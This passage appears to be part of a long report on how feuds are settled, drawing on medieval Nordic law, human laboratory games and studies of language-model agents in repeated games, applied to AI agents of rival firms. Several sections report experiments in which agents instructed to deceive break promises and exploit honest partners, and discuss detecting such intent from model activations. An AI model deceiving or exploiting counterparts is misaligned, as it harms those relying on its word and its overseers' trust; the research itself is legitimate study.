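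Norway went further with its Laws of the Land of the 1270s. According to the University of Bergen, they banned revenge, made the offender responsible instead of the family, and left punishment to the king's judges. The victim or next of kin received compensation, and the king collected a fine. The new system kept the old practice of rewarding confession. A killer who immediately admitted the act usually paid a fine, whereas a concealed killing was a crime that no payment could settle, according to the university's *Crime and punishment*.

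Iceland received similar laws after it submitted to the Norwegian king. Chieftains, who had depended on followers they protected in disputes, now held office from the king and had to prosecute their former friends. By about 1300, arbitration had almost disappeared. When Bishop Árni tried to keep arbitrating, royal officials objected because they were losing their share of the fines. An operator that keeps the penalties it imposes on AI agents would have the same reason to discourage private settlements.

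Sigurðsson credits the submission with bringing peace, but he compares the period after it with the decades from 1220 to 1260, when the Norwegian king was drawing rival chieftains into his service and backing them against one another. Later evidence supports his view better. *Manndráp verður að morði* (2019), a study of Icelandic slayings, finds almost no reports of killings among ordinary farmers between 1540 and 1650, when such killings were common elsewhere in the Nordic countries. Since those countries also had kings and courts, royal justice alone can't explain the difference.

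To keep the peace, state control has to last and people have to trust it. Ottoman commissions for reconciling blood feuds had only limited success in Albania. Feuds returned there when the communist state fell, and war returned among the Enga as colonial rule ended. Many Albanians still prefer the Kanun because they regard the courts as corrupt or ineffective. Fear of revenge may have made early royal justice work. Miller quotes the historian J. M. Wallace-Hadrill, who concluded that the Franks paid compensation because they feared both the feud and the king's officials.

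### What AI agents and their principals could copy

Feuding families could not change their identity. A Nuer debt in cattle might be collected a generation later, since everyone knew whose son the debtor was. An AI agent can disappear or change its name within minutes, but the firm behind it usually has a registered name, customers and property. The principal would therefore have to be the lasting party to a settlement, and settlements would not cover any agent that nobody can link to a principal.

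Kin could also pay in cattle, pigs or silver. Agents generally own nothing, so the money has to come from their principals or from deposits made in advance. Because firms keep accounts, they could agree on a price list for common harms, such as a sum per minute of outage, more easily than the English could agree on prices for injuries such as a lost toe. Differences in size would cause trouble, as differences in rank did, because a minute of downtime costs a large retailer far more than a small one.

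Reputation is harder to reproduce. An Icelandic chieftain who defied a verdict insulted the chieftains who had given it, and he might need them in his next dispute. Firms would face similar pressure only if others learned who had refused to pay and cared about it. The members of a wholesale exchange might do both, because they trade with one another every day. Two states running cyber agents against each other are more like two Nuer tribes, with no recognised go-between and no custom of compensation.

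Much of this ritual had practical uses that may also be relevant to software agents. The raised spear and the public gathering let people back down without looking weak, and a firm or government that fears looking weak has the same need. Its agent could accept a proposal from a neutral party that it would have rejected from the rival. Both sides would have to know the procedure beforehand, as the Nuer did, or one agent might mistake the other's ceremonial refusal for a real one.

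The length of a truce would also have to be set differently for agents. The Kanun's truces of a day and a month gave grieving people time to calm down and relatives time to travel. Agents don't need to calm down, but their principals need time to find out what happened. A truce between Alder's and Birch's agents would have to last until a person on each side had read the logs, which could take hours at night. Until then, both agents would have to block further traffic without striking back.

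## Laboratory experiments with people

Histories of feuds seldom show how much any one custom helped, because places with different customs also differed in wealth, weapons and rulers. In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition, such as how often accidents happen, and keep the rest of the game the same.

### Leniency under noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 volunteers at Harvard play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with execution errors. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the other player gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. After each move the game continued with probability 7/8, so a game lasted about eight moves. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew this rate and were told when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed the other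 player's.

In the results below, the return is the benefit to the other player divided by the cost of cooperating. Leniency is the share of cases in which a player kept cooperating after the other player's first defection. Forgiveness is the share of cases in which a player who had just retaliated went back to cooperating on the next move.

| Return | Moves reversed | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
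|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

Noise made people more lenient. At a return of 4, they let a first defection pass 42% of the time when there were no errors and 77% of the time when the computer reversed one move in sixteen. They cooperated about as much at that error rate as without errors. In a questionnaire afterwards, many said they had assumed that a first defection was an accident. When the computer reversed one move in eight, leniency was no longer enough to maintain cooperation.

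Leniency and forgiveness didn't always go together. At a return of 2, players overlooked most first defections but seldom went back to cooperating once they had retaliated. Players forgave nearly twice as often at a return of 2.5, which fits the theoretical finding that forgiveness requires a large enough benefit from cooperation.

To find out what rules people were following, Fudenberg and colleagues compared each player's choices in the last four games with 20 candidate strategies. They then simulated how each strategy would score against the mix of players they had found. With a return of 4 and one reversal in eight, the main results were:

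| Strategy | Share of players | Average points per game |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 |
| Retaliate once after two defections in a row (tit-for-two-tats) | 20% | 29.7 |
| Retaliate twice after two defections in a row | 12% | 29.6 |
| Defect forever after three bad moves in a row | 11% | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 29.0 |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 28.1 |
| Defect forever after one defection | 4% | 24.0 |
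| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 25.4 |

The lenient strategies earned only about 2% more than tit-for-tat. Giving up on cooperation after a single defection reduced earnings much more than playing tit-for-tat did, because an accident was bound to happen within a few moves. Most of the leniency came from players who counted defections, not from random forgiveness like that of generous tit-for-tat. At a return of 1.5, where always defecting is the only equilibrium, the ranking reversed: always defecting earned 3.7 points, tit-for-tat 2.4 and tit-for-two-tats 1.5.

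Lenient players could be exploited, but hardly anyone did so. Defecting on the first move and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have scored 0.2% more than the best cooperative strategy at a return of 4, and a similar strategy would have gained 5.3% at a return of 2. People may have missed these gains because they were small or because opening with a defection felt wrong. An AI agent trained to maximise its score might well find them.

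Kindness doesn't seem to explain the leniency. After the games, players could share money with a stranger, and those who gave more were no more lenient than the others. If leniency is mainly a sensible response to noise, software could adopt it without anything like human sympathy.

The leniency results in the Harvard study, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, have had less independent testing than the paper's reputation might suggest. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11. On average, the effects were about two thirds of their original size. From the Harvard study, they retested only the finding that people cooperate more at a return of 2 than at 1.5, not how often people were lenient or how well lenient strategies scored. FORRT's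 online atlas of replications records the retest of the cooperation finding as successful.

### Making intentions visible

If people are lenient because they can't tell accidents from attacks, showing them the difference should help. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, ran the game again with one move in eight reversed, but showed each player both the move the other had chosen and the move the computer had carried out. They compared 84 people who played this version with others who played with hidden intentions or without errors.

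| Return | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

At a return of 4, errors lowered cooperation by 19 percentage points, and visible intentions restored 16 of them. At a return of 1.5, visible intentions raised cooperation above the level without errors, though Rand and colleagues treat those two levels as roughly equal. Visible intentions also made it possible for cooperation to be an equilibrium at this low return.

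When a player's choice and the actual move differed, the other player responded to the choice in 82% of cases. Strategies were also simpler when intentions were visible. At a return of 4, 81% of cooperative players used rules that depended on at most the previous move, compared with 43% when intentions were hidden. Players in the earlier experiment had apparently used much of their longer memory to guess what the other side meant.

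Some players still reacted to outcomes. At the low return, about 15% also held accidental defections against the other side. At the high return, about 19% overlooked an attempted defection if the computer had turned it into cooperation. These tolerant players earned almost exactly as much as those who reacted only to intentions.

The wording of an explanation can also affect how intentional a bad outcome seems. In a follow-up with 96 people online, Rand and colleagues described the same random process as either an error or a lottery. People rated a bad outcome as less intentional after reading about an error (2.27 on a scale from 1 to 7) than after reading about a lottery (3.33). A firm whose agent has caused an outage might therefore do better to explain which component failed than to say that such things sometimes happen.

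Nobody could lie about their intentions in this game, because the computer recorded each choice before any error occurred. An AI agent's own account of what it meant to do may be false, but a wholesale exchange could get more reliable evidence by logging the commands that agents issue. For example, the log might show that Alder's agent requested one stock query and that a faulty update repeated it.

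### Escalation without malice

People can also escalate a quarrel while trying to return exactly what they received. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues tested six pairs of people who took turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor started the exchange by pressing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a letter. Each person was then told to press for three seconds with the same force they had just felt. Neither knew what instructions the other had received.

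The force increased in every pair, by 38% per turn on average, and after eight turns it was more than ten times as strong as at the start. In the terms used for retaliation, the response ratio was 1.38, although everyone was aiming for 1. Both people could have said truthfully that the other was pressing harder.

A second experiment identified the cause. Twelve other people felt a force from the motor and then had to reproduce it on their own finger. They pressed too hard when they used their other hand, but were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the effects of the body's movements and reduces the resulting sensation, so a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves.

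Software doesn't have this reflex, but its measurements could be biased in a similar way. Birch's agent can count every order Birch loses in an outage, but it can measure only the traffic it sends to Alder, not the orders Alder loses. If it tries to match the harm Birch suffered with the harm it can observe itself causing, it will overshoot. The joystick result suggests measuring both harms the same way, for instance with outage times recorded by the exchange.

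An agent that knows its bias can correct for it by aiming lower, as it can when it overestimates its losses. An agent that overshoots by 38% would have to aim below 0.72 times the harm it received to avoid escalating.

### When the punished can strike back

Much of the research on punishment uses a public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally. The group earns most if everybody contributes everything, but each member earns more by keeping the money. In a second stage, members can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Punishment often raises contributions, but in the standard version the punished player can't respond directly, so a spiral can't develop.

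In 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis added a third stage, in which players had one opportunity to punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. The added stage made cooperators less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

In 2011, Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann let players keep retaliating against each other over several stages. Long feuds were rare, partly because players held back from punishments that might start one. A system can therefore have few feuds and still work badly, if people tolerate free riders because they fear retaliation.

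Feuds also depend on the number of players. Katrin Fehl and colleagues (2012) compared a two-person prisoner's dilemma with a public goods game, allowing repeated punishment in both. Pairs rarely punished and hardly ever had vendettas. In the groups, players often retaliated, and some kept retaliating at great cost, especially when the first punishment was unjustified or ambiguous. A few delayed their punishment until the last possible moment, apparently to avoid a response. Cooperation still rose in these groups, so retaliation against punishers does not always destroy it.

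In another public goods experiment from 2012, Nikiforakis, Charles Noussair and Tom Wilkening found that punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud when there was more than one plausible standard of fair behaviour. The possibility of feuds sustained cooperation, but the cost of feuding cancelled out the group's gains from cooperating.

These experiments suggest that feuds are least likely between two players, or in groups where everyone agrees on what counts as an offence. Cooperation is most at risk when fear of retaliation stops people from punishing free riders. A wholesale exchange with many members could reduce both risks by publishing limits on query rates, so that an agent that exceeds the limit cannot plausibly claim that a temporary block was an unprovoked attack.

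### Punishing under doubt

In the experiments on feuds, players knew how much the others had contributed. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) made this information unreliable. People still punished readily, even when there was a considerable chance that they were wrong. Once the information was more than slightly inaccurate, groups that could punish were worse off than groups that couldn't.

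Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied longer games, with 339 participants in Sydney. Groups of three played 50 rounds. In each round, every member either kept 20 points or contributed them, which gave all three members 10 points each. In half of the conditions, the public record showed one contribution in ten as a failure to contribute. Players could then spend points on punishment, each of which removed 3 points from the target in some groups and 6 in others. The average earnings per round, after the costs of punishment, were:

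| | No punishment | Each point removes 3 | Each point removes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| One contribution in ten misrecorded | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |

With faulty records, the weaker punishment raised average contributions from 4.0 to 9.6 points. This alone would have brought earnings to 24.8 points, but punishing and being punished reduced the average player's earnings by 5.7 points. Contributors who were punished were also less likely to contribute in the next round, and false records made this happen more often. There were few independent groups, and in a direct comparison of group averages, chance alone would produce a drop in earnings as large as that from 22.02 to 19.10 points about one time in three, although Ambrus and Greiner call the decrease significant in their summary.

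Harsh punishment did better than mild punishment under noise, as theory predicts when the culprit is uncertain. However, players could not retaliate directly, and they saw one another's records in random order, which made it hard to single out a punisher in later rounds.

Uncertainty about how severe a punishment will be is also harmful. In Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak's *The cost of noise* (2021), 320 people from 41 countries played an online public goods game in groups of four. Everyone knew exactly what the others had contributed. In the control groups, each coin spent on punishment removed three coins from the target. In the noisiest groups, it removed zero to six coins, three on average.

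Average earnings fell from 10.1 coins a round in the control groups to 5.6 in the noisiest ones. A group that never contributed and never punished would have earned 10. The share of players who punished at least one other player in a round rose from 35% to 53%. Spending on punishing people who had contributed more than the punisher roughly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.93 coins. Players also hedged by contributing less, and the share who contributed at least eight of their ten coins fell from 62% to 31%.

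In an experiment by Salahshour and colleagues, players who had been punished in one round punished others more in the next. Identities were hidden, so players could not be sure they were punishing the person responsible. The researchers think that unjustified punishments may have provoked anger and spite, but the experiment was not designed to establish the cause. The lesson for AI agents is to avoid retaliation with unpredictable effects. Suspending a rival's account for ten minutes has a known duration, whereas flooding its server may slow it down a little or shut it down for a day.

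People lose less in this way when they can get better information before punishing. In *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas*, most participants paid a modest price to find out what others had really done, and those who didn't pay rarely punished. Groups were better off even after paying for the information. This is the closest experimental parallel to having Birch's agent check its logs or query Alder's agent before it responds.

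Taking the decision to punish away from individual victims can also help. Ambrus and Greiner (2015), in *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, let groups decide by majority vote whether to punish a member. Voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, with or without faulty records, mainly because majorities rarely punished people who had contributed. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment but does not increase cooperation*, a central authority held the power to punish. Under moderate noise, punishment escalated among peers, who often punished cooperators, while the authority avoided this mistake. However, central punishment did not increase cooperation.

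Outsiders also seem to punish more readily when the evidence is better. *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, by Baumann and Friehe, reports this result from an experiment about taking money from others. The third parties took no account of how much harm the suspect had done or how severe the penalty was. People tempted to take money responded to the likelihood of punishment but not to its size. An arbitrator known to find the right culprit may therefore deter more offences than one who imposes large penalties on doubtful evidence. These experiments did not test go-betweens as a remedy, because none of the third parties acted as one.

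### Apologies compared with money

In theory, an apology works only if the offender gives something up to make it. Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe tested part of this theory in 2009, using imagined offences and a game in which a partner treated participants unfairly. People considered an apology more sincere when the offender had made such a sacrifice. A later study by Ohtsubo and colleagues found the same pattern in seven countries, including Chile, Indonesia and the United States. The sacrifice works as a signal, so in principle any money the offender gives up need not go to the victim. But seeming sincere is only one step towards forgiveness, and asking people to imagine an offence reveals little about what they would do after a real one.

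Field experiments with customers have measured behaviour directly, with conflicting results. Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2010) worked with a company that sold goods on eBay and asked customers who had left negative or neutral reviews to withdraw them. About 45% of those who received an apology did so, compared with about 23% of those offered a few euros.

Basil Halperin, Benjamin Ho, John List and Ian Muir (2022) found the opposite in an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip. An apology without a coupon did little to bring customers back, and repeated apologies could be worse than none.

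The results may differ because the eBay seller offered money in exchange for a changed review, which could look like a bribe, whereas Uber sent its coupon with an apology and asked for no favour in return. The eBay study also measured whether customers changed a review, which takes a few clicks, while the Uber study measured whether they booked another ride, which means trusting the company again.

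For rival firms, the Uber result is probably the better guide, because they too have to decide whether to continue a relationship. But an unhappy customer can only leave, whereas a rival's agent might also knock out the company's servers. A person also has to spend some time writing an apology, while a language model can produce thousands at almost no cost, so the recipient has even more reason to look for a payment or repair along with the apology.

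### When a fine becomes a price

A fixed payment for harm could also encourage the harm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes picked up their children late. Six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about three dollars, for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late pickups roughly doubled over the following weeks, and they stayed at the higher level after the centres abolished the fine.

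Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Afterwards they could see it as payment for extra care. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had not known what might happen if they came late too often, and learned from the fine that the worst was 10 shekels. Either explanation is a problem for a price list of harms between AI agents. If Alder knows that a minute of disruption costs a fixed sum, its agent may disrupt Birch whenever the expected profit is higher.

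This objection applies more to low payments than to restitution itself. In the game used earlier, any payment of more than 2 points deters defection, so full restitution of 3 points is enough. But if Birch can trace only half of the harms to Alder, the average payment falls to 1.5 points and defection is profitable again. Deterring it would then require Alder to pay more than 4 points for each harm that Birch can trace.

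People's sense of obligation is harder to restore, and the day-care centres could not restore it by removing the fine. An AI agent may have no sense of obligation and treat every penalty as a price from the start, but its principal's staff can still come to see sabotage as an ordinary business expense. One safeguard is to keep payments for accidents separate from penalties for deliberate attacks, and to let the exchange suspend a repeat offender even if it pays promptly.

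### Small stakes and student samples

Participants in the Harvard experiment earned $22 on average for about 90 minutes. Those in Sydney earned about 29 Australian dollars, and the online players in the study of noisy punishment received £3.75 plus a bonus of up to £6. These small stakes are adequate for comparing conditions, because people played for the same amounts whether intentions were visible or hidden. The results are less useful for predicting how often a firm would forgive an attack that cost it a million dollars. Higher stakes make peace more valuable but also make it more dangerous to leave an attack unanswered. As in the theoretical models, nobody could put a rival out of business.

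The choice of participants matters more for some results than for others. The tendency to press too hard comes from a basic process in the nervous system, so there is little reason to think it is limited to one social group, although six pairs are too few to establish the 38% average precisely. Punishment depends much more on culture. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same public goods game with students in 16 cities. Students in Boston and Nottingham rarely punished people who had contributed more than they had, while students in Athens and Muscat often did. AI agents trained on different data or for different purposes could vary as widely, so results from one population of agents may not apply to another.

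Participants also played with their own money, whereas a firm's agent acts for a principal who may never see the exchange. The prisoner's dilemma games with errors were also short. When one move in eight goes wrong, the chance that a strict tit-for-tat player cooperates drops below three quarters within three moves. Eight moves were therefore enough for errors to reduce cooperation, but too few to show how people would end a quarrel that had already lasted hundreds of moves.

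## Language models in repeated games

Researchers have run many of the same games with language models in place of people. A prompt gives the model the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far. The model picks one of two options, and a program adds the result to the history and prompts the model again. The games are cheap to run, so researchers can repeat the same decision fifty times and count how often the model picks each option.

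Early results suggested that a strong model would be bad at restoring cooperation after a defection. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. Renaming the options or expressing the payoffs in dollars made little difference.

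When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. It had a reason to defect, because it knew how many rounds there would be and its opponent never punished defection. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again after a defection. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that other models of the time (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) cooperated more than people usually do in this game.

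Model families also differ in how readily they forgive. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one of them, three models played each other, a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. After being exploited, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated on the next move 62.6% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.1%.

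Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, so a player gained by defecting once against anyone who forgave more than about 26% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o mini both forgave far more often than that. Successful players multiplied between rounds of the tournament, and Gemini grew from four copies to six. Claude still ended with five copies, compared with three for GPT-4o mini.

A model's forgiveness also depended on its opponents. In a tournament with ten classic programs, GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of the time and Gemini 3.4%. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept putting a random player back into the population, GPT-4o mini's rate rose to 23.4% and Gemini's to 11.0%. The models may have treated some defections as random, or they may have met different situations. Each tournament ran only once, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

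### What five models do after a defection

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the problem of changing opponents. They described the outcome of the previous round to each model and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. They called the options L and R so that the wording would not reveal the game. All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. The table shows how often they cooperated after the other outcomes. The last column, calculated from these rates, gives the average number of moves that two copies of the model would need to return to mutual cooperation after one accidental defection, assuming no further errors.

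| Model | After being exploited | After exploiting the other side | After mutual defection | Moves to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | 100% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | 3.9 |

Four of the five models always retaliated immediately. People in the Harvard experiments were more lenient. At the highest return, they let a first defection pass 42% of the time, even in games without errors.

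Two copies of GPT-4o would defect forever after one accident. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would fall into the same echo as two tit-for-tat players, because the exploited copy always defects while the other always goes back to cooperating. Llama breaks the echo by sometimes forgiving. GPT-5 breaks it by defecting again about half the time after exploiting its opponent, which leads to mutual defection, after which both copies cooperate. Cooperating after mutual defection leaves GPT-5 as exposed to a constant defector as win-stay, lose-shift is.

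The recovery times assume that the models look only at the last round. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 retaliated for longer, defecting if it had been exploited two rounds earlier even if both sides had cooperated in the last round. The prompts also did not mention errors, and mentioning them had made a large difference to GPT-4's behavior.

A principal's instructions can override these tendencies. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost always. A firm could easily write a similar instruction without meaning to start a conflict. When Pal and colleagues told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to constant defection, except that GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated on the first move.

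### Messages under noise

Rival agents can also talk to each other. Game theorists call messages that are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs "cheap talk", and a player has no obvious reason to believe them. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether such messages help when agents make mistakes. It used Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, in 30-round prisoner's dilemma games. A program reversed one intended move in ten, and the prompt included a warning that either player might occasionally take an unintended action.

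Each agent had a private instruction. Neutral agents were told only to maximise their payoff, benevolent agents not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive agents to mislead others for their own benefit. Every pairing played 15 games without messages and 15 in which each agent could send one sentence per round.

Without messages, the neutral agents played like harsh versions of tit-for-tat, such as one that answers each defection with two. After mutual defection, they cooperated only 9% of the time. With messages, this rose to 22%, and they played more like forgiving versions of tit-for-tat.

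Two of the games show how messages helped. In a silent game, one agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then fell out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on. Both did so in round 18 and in most of the remaining rounds. Messages let an agent state its plans directly, so its rival doesn't have to guess them from past moves, some of which were accidents.

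Messages helped because most of them were true. Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate and benevolent agents broke none, while deceptive agents broke 84%. Lying did not improve an agent's score in the two-player game, because the victim could stop cooperating. A deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points a round against a neutral one, while two neutral agents playing each other averaged 2.33 each.

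Even so, 2.33 points is a poor result. At this error rate, two strict tit-for-tat programs would average about 2.37 points over 30 rounds without communicating, and two generous ones that forgave a third of defections would average about 2.75. The prompt may partly explain the low score. It gave the chance of another round as 70%, which is barely high enough for retaliation to deter defection, so a player can safely forgive only about one defection in twenty. A prompt that gave a higher chance might have led to more forgiveness.

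Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs of intent inside the model. In rounds where a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate, they compared the defections it chose with those that occurred because the program reversed its choice to cooperate. The wording of the agent's private reasoning did not help to tell them apart. The model's activations, the numbers its network computes while producing an answer, separated the two perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidental reversals. In the experiments with people, making intentions visible restored most of the cooperation lost to errors. Reading activations might do something similar for AI agents, but Birch cannot read them in Alder's model, so Alder or an auditor with access to the model would have to do it.

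### Why messages helped exploiters in a group

The same kind of message made exploitation more profitable in a four-player game. The agents shared a supply of apples, and in each round every agent chose to harvest or to clean up waste. The harvesters split the apples, and the cleaners got nothing. Unless two agents cleaned each round, waste built up and eventually reduced the harvest.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues put one deceptive agent into groups of three honest ones. The average points per round were:

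| Group | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent agents | no | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Three benevolent agents | yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Three neutral agents | no | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Three neutral agents | yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

When the agents could send messages, the deceptive agent promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The honest agents cleaned on 71% to 78% of their moves, up from 62% or 63% without messages. The extra cleaning increased the total harvest, but the deceptive agent's harvest rose by more than the total did, so the honest agents together harvested less than they had without messages.

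In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a broken promise can defect against the liar without hurting anyone else, but in the apple game, the only way to punish a liar is to stop cleaning, which also reduces the harvest for the honest agents. Messages went to the whole group, so no single agent had a particular reason to challenge a false one. The agents could see each other's actions in earlier rounds but could not exclude a cheat from the harvest. The operator of a wholesale exchange could do that by suspending one member while continuing to serve the rest.

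### Retaliation, restraint or missing information

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) staged a betrayal in a market game to see how a model would respond. Two producers each chose how much to make, and the more they made in total, the less each unit earned. Two agents running Google's Gemini Pro each gradually cut output from 5 units to 3.75, which raised each one's profit from 25 to about 28 points a round.

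In round 6, Yao and colleagues made one producer increase its output to 5.625 units, its most profitable response to the other agent's 3.75. The other agent retaliated by raising its output back to 5. In round 7, they made the first producer cut its output to 2.5, and the other agent returned to 3.75. The retaliation added two thirds as much output as the betrayal had, a response ratio low enough for a cycle of retaliation to die out.

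The cut to 2.5 units, which Yao and colleagues call an apology, was a real concession, because it left the other agent with more profit than ordinary cooperation did. It is unknown whether words alone would have worked. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studies apologies and compensation between agents directly. The test is also only a single illustrated run. The prompt for a companion game told agents to punish anyone who exploited them, so the agents may have been following instructions when they retaliated. In larger groups, agents that could see only the total output behaved erratically and did not settle into cooperation, apparently because they needed to know which agent had done what.

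*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found almost no retaliation among agents playing a ten-round public goods game. The agents played in groups of four, and each could spend one token to remove three from another player. They ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. In similar experiments, people who have been punished often punish others more.

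This doesn't necessarily show restraint, because the agents may not have known that they had been punished. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only what each member contributed in the current round, so agents that saw nothing else couldn't tell whether anyone had punished them. Teo's program also counted any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment, which could have hidden some retaliation.

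When agents did punish, only the largest of the six model sizes clearly targeted low contributors. In three of the other five, members who contributed more received more punishment, and in two of those three this happened even in the first round, before anyone could have been retaliating. The chance to punish lowered final-round contributions in these groups by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas among people it raises them by about 12.

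Other results suggest that models do react to events described in the prompt. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would contribute, it gave roughly half a token more for each extra token from them, which is close to the human pattern. The smallest model in that test responded much less. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, report that models took about four rounds to adjust after an opponent changed strategy, while people took about five. That comparison involved only ten people, and elsewhere the paper describes the models as slower than people.

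Models resemble people less in how their behaviour changes over a game. Teo's agents kept their contributions steady or raised them, whereas people's contributions fall. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of twelve models reproduced that fall. None had a cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma within the human range of 20% to 50%; each either cooperated much more than people or did not cooperate at all. Leniency measured in people is therefore a poor guide to how any particular model will behave.

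To distinguish restraint from a failure to keep track, researchers would have to tell an agent who had punished it, check some rounds later that it could still report this, and then give it a chance to retaliate. An agent that remembers being punished and still doesn't retaliate may be safe to deploy next to a rival, but one that has lost track might start retaliating as soon as its developer improves its memory.

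### How much depends on the prompt

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour more than switching to another model does. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) showed this in ten-round prisoner's dilemma games between copies of the same model. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, but the prompt described it in plain prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table. In an expanded study that October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, GPT-5.2 cooperated on 98% of its moves with the prose version and 23% with the bullet list.

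Ye and colleagues also varied how they described the game, for instance in moral terms or in terms of risk, and how they presented past moves. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced in the October study. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
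|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The format of the history mattered least and had a clear effect only on GPT-5.2. This is mildly reassuring for cases where agents keep their records in different formats, although every version of the history in the experiment described the same events correctly.

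Prompt format often had a larger effect when a model played against a copy of itself. Switching from prose to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed programs, but by 75 points against a copy. Each copy responds to the other's defections, so a slightly more hostile start can grow into lasting conflict. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek. If two rival firms use the same model, their agents could therefore end up mostly cooperating or mostly in conflict because of how the firms laid out their prompts.

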